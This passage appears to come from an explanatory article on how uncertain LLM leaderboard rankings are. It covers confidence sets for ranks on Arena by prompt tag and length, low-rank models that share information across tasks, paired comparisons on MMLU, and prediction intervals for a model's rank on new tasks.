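
Combinations of tags give the clearest evidence that rankings depend on the prompts. For complex coding prompts with six tags, Grok-4's confidence set contained only last place, while Qwen-Max's covered ranks 1 to 3. For creative prompts, Grok-4's set contained only first place, and Qwen-Max's covered ranks 4 to 10. A single overall score cannot represent this reversal, even if the votes determine that score precisely.

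The isolated results call for more caution because each set's 95% guarantee does not extend to a result picked out from the 100 sets. A Bonferroni correction for the nine gaps between Grok-4 and its rivals for one tag gives a critical value of 2.77. Correcting for all 450 gaps, 45 for each of ten tags, raises it to 3.87, so Grok-4's first place for specificity would remain statistically resolved only if every rival were at least 3.87 standard errors behind.

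Real prompts also tend to have more than one tag. For example, a request for brand names combining Lego and resume building was tagged with domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy. The result for specificity alone therefore relies both on direct evidence from prompts of that kind and on the assumption that tag effects are additive.

The fit also drops ties and treats the turns of one conversation as independent comparisons. If each conversation had three turns and the errors in any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard errors would be about 41% larger than this assumption implies, and the rank sets would be too narrow.

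In a separate analysis, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 comparisons to let the scores of five older models depend on prompt length. These rank sets are simultaneous across the five models at any one length, but not across lengths. The sets resolve the order of nine of the ten pairs, all but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, for prompts of 14 to 87 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). They resolve five pairs between 240 and 350 tokens, and none from 1,127 tokens onwards.

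Resolution is lost at long prompt lengths partly because the statistical model assumes that each score changes linearly with length. At extreme lengths, the baseline scores matter little and the order depends almost entirely on how quickly each score changes. The data could not distinguish these rates for any pair of models. The votes therefore did not determine an order for very long prompts, though the models may still differ in how well they handle them.

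### Sharing information across tasks

If a model's strengths on different tasks are related, votes on one task can improve the estimates for another. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) put the scores in a table with one row per task and one column per model. They assume that a few shared abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, explain all the scores. A model's score on a task is the sum of its abilities, each weighted by how much it matters for that task. The number of shared abilities is the table's matrix rank, which is unrelated to a model's rank on the leaderboard.

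Sharing abilities across tasks reduces the number of free parameters. Fitting thirty models separately on each of ten tasks requires 10 × 29 = 290. With r shared abilities, the number is r(39 − r), which is 74 for two abilities and 108 for three. The same votes therefore provide more data per parameter.

The procedure for estimating the ranking has four steps:

1. Split the comparisons into three independent parts.
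2. Use one part to fit all the scores together, with a penalty that favours a small number of shared abilities.
3. Use another part to improve the estimate of each model's abilities, then use the last part to improve the estimate of how much each task depends on them.
4. Multiply the two sets of estimates to get a score for every model on every task, and sort the models within each task.

The refinement matters because a fit that is accurate on average can still have large errors in a few scores, and one such error near the top-k cutoff can change which models are ranked in the top k.

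To make confidence statements, Li and colleagues estimate the gaps separately and use a multiplier bootstrap to build simultaneous intervals, from which they derive rank sets and top-k statements for each task. On Arena data for ten task categories and thirty leading models, the method identified the top k models much more accurately than separate Bradley-Terry fits when tasks had few votes. Its rank sets and top-k statements were also more informative.

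These gains depend on the shared structure being real. If a model were unusually good at one task in a way the shared abilities did not explain, the fit would pull its score on that task towards the common pattern, and its interval could be narrow but centred on the wrong value. The theory also assumes that every task and every pair of models has a roughly similar chance of being selected, but Arena has often favoured some pairs.

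### Benchmarks with shared questions

On a benchmark, every model answers the same questions, so an analyst can compare two models question by question, which removes the variation in difficulty that affects both. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with accuracies of 80% and 78%, and exactly one model is correct on 10% of the questions. Treating the results as separate samples gives the 2-point difference a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 1.0 points, so the difference is about 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.1.

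The precision also depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* used results for 15 models on 57 subjects from MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 different prompt wordings. This gives 570,000 scored answers per model. The paper built marginal 95% rank sets from paired t-tests with Holm's correction and repeated the analysis for three choices of unit:

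| Unit of comparison | Number of units | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Individual answers, treated as independent | Every model has a single rank |
| Prompt wording | 100 | Wording, with subjects and questions fixed | Almost as clear |
| Subject | 57 | Subjects and their questions | Rank sets overlap |

All three analyses use the same average scores but estimate different kinds of error. Treating every answer as independent ignores that answers to the same question or within the same subject are similar. That analysis supports a ranking on this set of answers, but not on new subjects. When subjects are treated as the independent units instead, three models could each be fourth.

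The smaller number of subjects does not explain the wider rank sets. With a random selection of 57 of the 100 prompt wordings, the rankings were almost as clear as with all 100. Models' relative performance therefore varies more between subjects than between wordings.

Many subjects provided almost no information about how the models ranked. In 27 of the 57, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. To remove these subjects without invalidating the final rank sets, the paper used 30% of its error allowance to find them and the other 70% to rank the models on the remaining subjects.

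A resolved difference can also be too small to matter. When the paper counted a model as better only if its accuracy was more than 2 percentage points higher, the rank sets overlapped for all three choices of unit. A minimum gap can be set for Bradley-Terry scores too. If a useful advantage in the five-model example means winning more than 52% of battles, the gap must exceed 14 points. Tukey's intervals lie entirely above zero for seven pairs, but entirely above 14 points for only five.

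### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs a prediction interval for a model's rank on a task that is not on the leaderboard. The method starts with the model's rank set for each observed task. The interval runs from a low quantile of the best ranks in those sets to a high quantile of the worst ranks.

If each task's rank set has error rate a and the quantiles add error rate b, the interval contains the model's true rank on a new task with probability at least 1 − a − b. This requires the new task to come from the same population as the observed tasks.

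Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 tabular datasets. They set a = 5% and b = 50%, so each model's interval runs from its 13th-smallest best rank to its 39th-smallest worst rank. Because the guaranteed coverage is only 45%, the interval describes a model's typical range of ranks rather than near-certain limits.

A confidence set for the average ranking shrinks as evidence accumulates, but a prediction interval may not. In simulations, adding tasks left the prediction interval's width about the same, because a model's true rank differs between tasks. The simulations also confirmed that bootstrapping ranks on each task can be unreliable. With tied models, the bootstrap sets contained the true rank only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for sets based on pairwise tests.

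The method needs many tasks to give a strong guarantee. With N tasks, the interval covers every possible rank unless b is at least 2/(N + 1). For ten categories, that minimum is about 18%, so the guarantee cannot reach 82%. Arena's categories were also chosen, not randomly sampled from the tasks people might have.

### Where battles and benchmarks agree

In both kinds of data, differences between tasks can matter more than small differences in an overall score. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones. On MMLU, the rank sets showed one clear best model for clinical knowledge but hardly distinguished the models for virology.

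They also agree that first place is often uncertain, both on the benchmarks in *The Leaderboard Lottery* and on Arena's mathematics board.

Benchmarks with fixed questions can separate close models more easily than battles can, because comparing models on the same questions removes the effect of question difficulty. Battles lack this advantage, and each vote also reflects one person's taste. However, asking more questions on the same subjects does not remove the uncertainty about how models will rank on other subjects. Similarly, more votes on Arena's current mix of prompts make its overall ranking more precise but do not show which model would win on a different mix.
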